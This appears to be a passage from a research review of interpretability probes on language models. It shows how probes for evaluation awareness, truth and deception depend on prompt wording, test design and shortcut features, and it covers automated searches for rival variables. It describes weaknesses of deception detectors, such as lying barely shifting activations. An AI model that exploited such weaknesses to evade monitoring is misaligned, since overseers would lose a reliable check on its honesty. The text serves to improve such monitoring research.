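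Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a crossed design to measure how wording affects probes for evaluation awareness. Noël put identical tasks inside six framings that presented them as an evaluation and six that presented them as ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairings of an evaluation framing with an ordinary-use framing gave a direction, the difference between their average activations. Noël then scored each direction on the same 400 test items in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

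The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across pairs, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who used only one pair could have reported that larger models are more aware of being tested, or that they are less aware. Two published studies found opposite trends, and both of their correlations lie within this range. Each correlation is noisy because it covers only four models, but the trend for a given pair was much the same on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families gave similarly wide ranges.

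Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. A much larger part arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording, a problem that can be fixed with more wordings but not with more test items. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, but that no number of pairs would be enough given the differences Noël actually measured.

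Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Ying and colleagues' results on truth probes showed that low cosines alone are weak evidence, but here the scores changed as well.

The test items and the scoring method add to the problem. A classifier that only counted words distinguished the evaluation items from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction related to format will do well. The published studies score a direction by its largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, so an inverted probe counts as a success. When Noël randomly flipped the labels that define one published direction, the meaningless directions this produced still reached 70–116% of the published scores.

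Retraining a probe for every prompt can create differences that aren't in the network. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts. Probes retrained on the ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials, as if some prompts had inverted the representation of truth. A fixed probe, trained on one reference prompt, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

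Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes probes that read a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its honesty. Three versions of the question gave median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. This is probably because honest and dishonest responses get the same follow-up question, so its wording can't become a proxy for honesty, whereas in the other two experiments the wording defined the classes.

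### One neuron, several meanings

The name people give a unit similarly depends on which corpus they search for the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), found that a single neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode a different simple concept in each corpus they searched, as did combinations of neurons. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, which each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

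Suppose a neuron responds to lists of names. The texts that activate it most might be team line-ups in sports news and cast lists in film reviews. Someone who saw only the sports news would call it a sports neuron, and could confirm that label on thousands of new sports articles. Looking at the top texts from several corpora is an easy way to catch this mistake, and amounts to a transfer test for the label.

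### Rivals that nobody named

A probe's results on any finite test set are consistent with many descriptions of what it tracks. A pass rules out only the variables that the test varied independently of the target. Testing every combination of variables is impractical because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so ten nuisance variables and a target would need 2,048.

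Testing on several datasets can exclude some variables that nobody has thought of, because a proxy has to agree with the target in every dataset to pass every test. If an accidental correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative in each new dataset, the chance that it is positive in all of six datasets is 1 in 64. But many correlations aren't accidental. Common belief, for example, will match truth in nearly every dataset. Similarly, if one language model wrote all the deceptive examples, its writing style will correlate with deception across the datasets.

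Language models can now help to look for candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
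3. A screening test looks at conflict cases, where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it predicts. It keeps a pattern if the classifier still chooses the predicted label too often.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts, another checks that the right answer hasn't changed, and the change in the classifier's output shows whether it relied on the pattern.

On a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither, the search found ten patterns. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was strongly correlated with the contradiction label, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither classifier relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't show that a network uses it. On sentiment data, none of the 13 patterns with enough cases to test passed the last step. Ravuru and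 Srivastava expected this because words like "excellent" directly express sentiment.

For toxic comments, the patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators labelled, but missed "male" and "female". A search based on single-word statistics found only insults and none of the groups. Retraining the last layer of BERT on data balanced with these patterns raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 59% to 72%, about as much as balancing by human labels had in earlier work.

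These successes may overstate how well the search would do on an unfamiliar dataset. Researchers had already published the main biases in the sentence-pair data, and a language model trained on their papers could propose the same patterns from memory. Topic, tone and other properties that depend on meaning are also hard to capture in a program, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. When they applied the first two steps to data about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates survived, and they couldn't tell whether the data had no shortcuts or only shortcuts that their programs can't describe. The most worrying rival variables for a probe that reads "truth" or "deception" are ones that such programs can't describe.

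Automated searches in images have similar limits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that groups images by the parts that influenced a classifier's decision. In one medical dataset, the method picked up a black bar across a few images instead of the colour differences it was supposed to find. In portraits, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Such a search is hard to score, because the background may well have been a real shortcut that nobody had labelled. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search that needs only a classifier's output probabilities, but the user must start it with a description such as "a picture of a bird".

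Knowing which features a probe is likely to use helps when a search returns more candidates than anyone can test. A 2026 experiment measured this for 37 features of text, such as language, code and lying. In each trial, two features were perfectly correlated in the training data. For example, all the Spanish texts were code and all the English texts were prose. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code, so the classifier's answers showed which feature it used. When the classifier was a probe, one number per feature, called its *strength*, correctly predicted which feature the probe would use for 96.5% of the pairs left out when calculating the strengths.

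How strongly a probe relied on a feature roughly matched how far that feature moved the average activations. Spanish and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making the lies in a text more blatant or naming the intended feature in a prompt hardly changed how much the probe relied on each feature. Naming the feature did help when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model instead of training a probe.

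Most of these trials used one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and perfectly correlated features, so the ranking may differ for other models or weaker correlations. It also covers only the listed features, but the pattern suggests looking for others among differences that run through the whole text. If lying changes the activations so little, a lie detector could instead learn any of these differences, such as which model wrote the deceptive examples.
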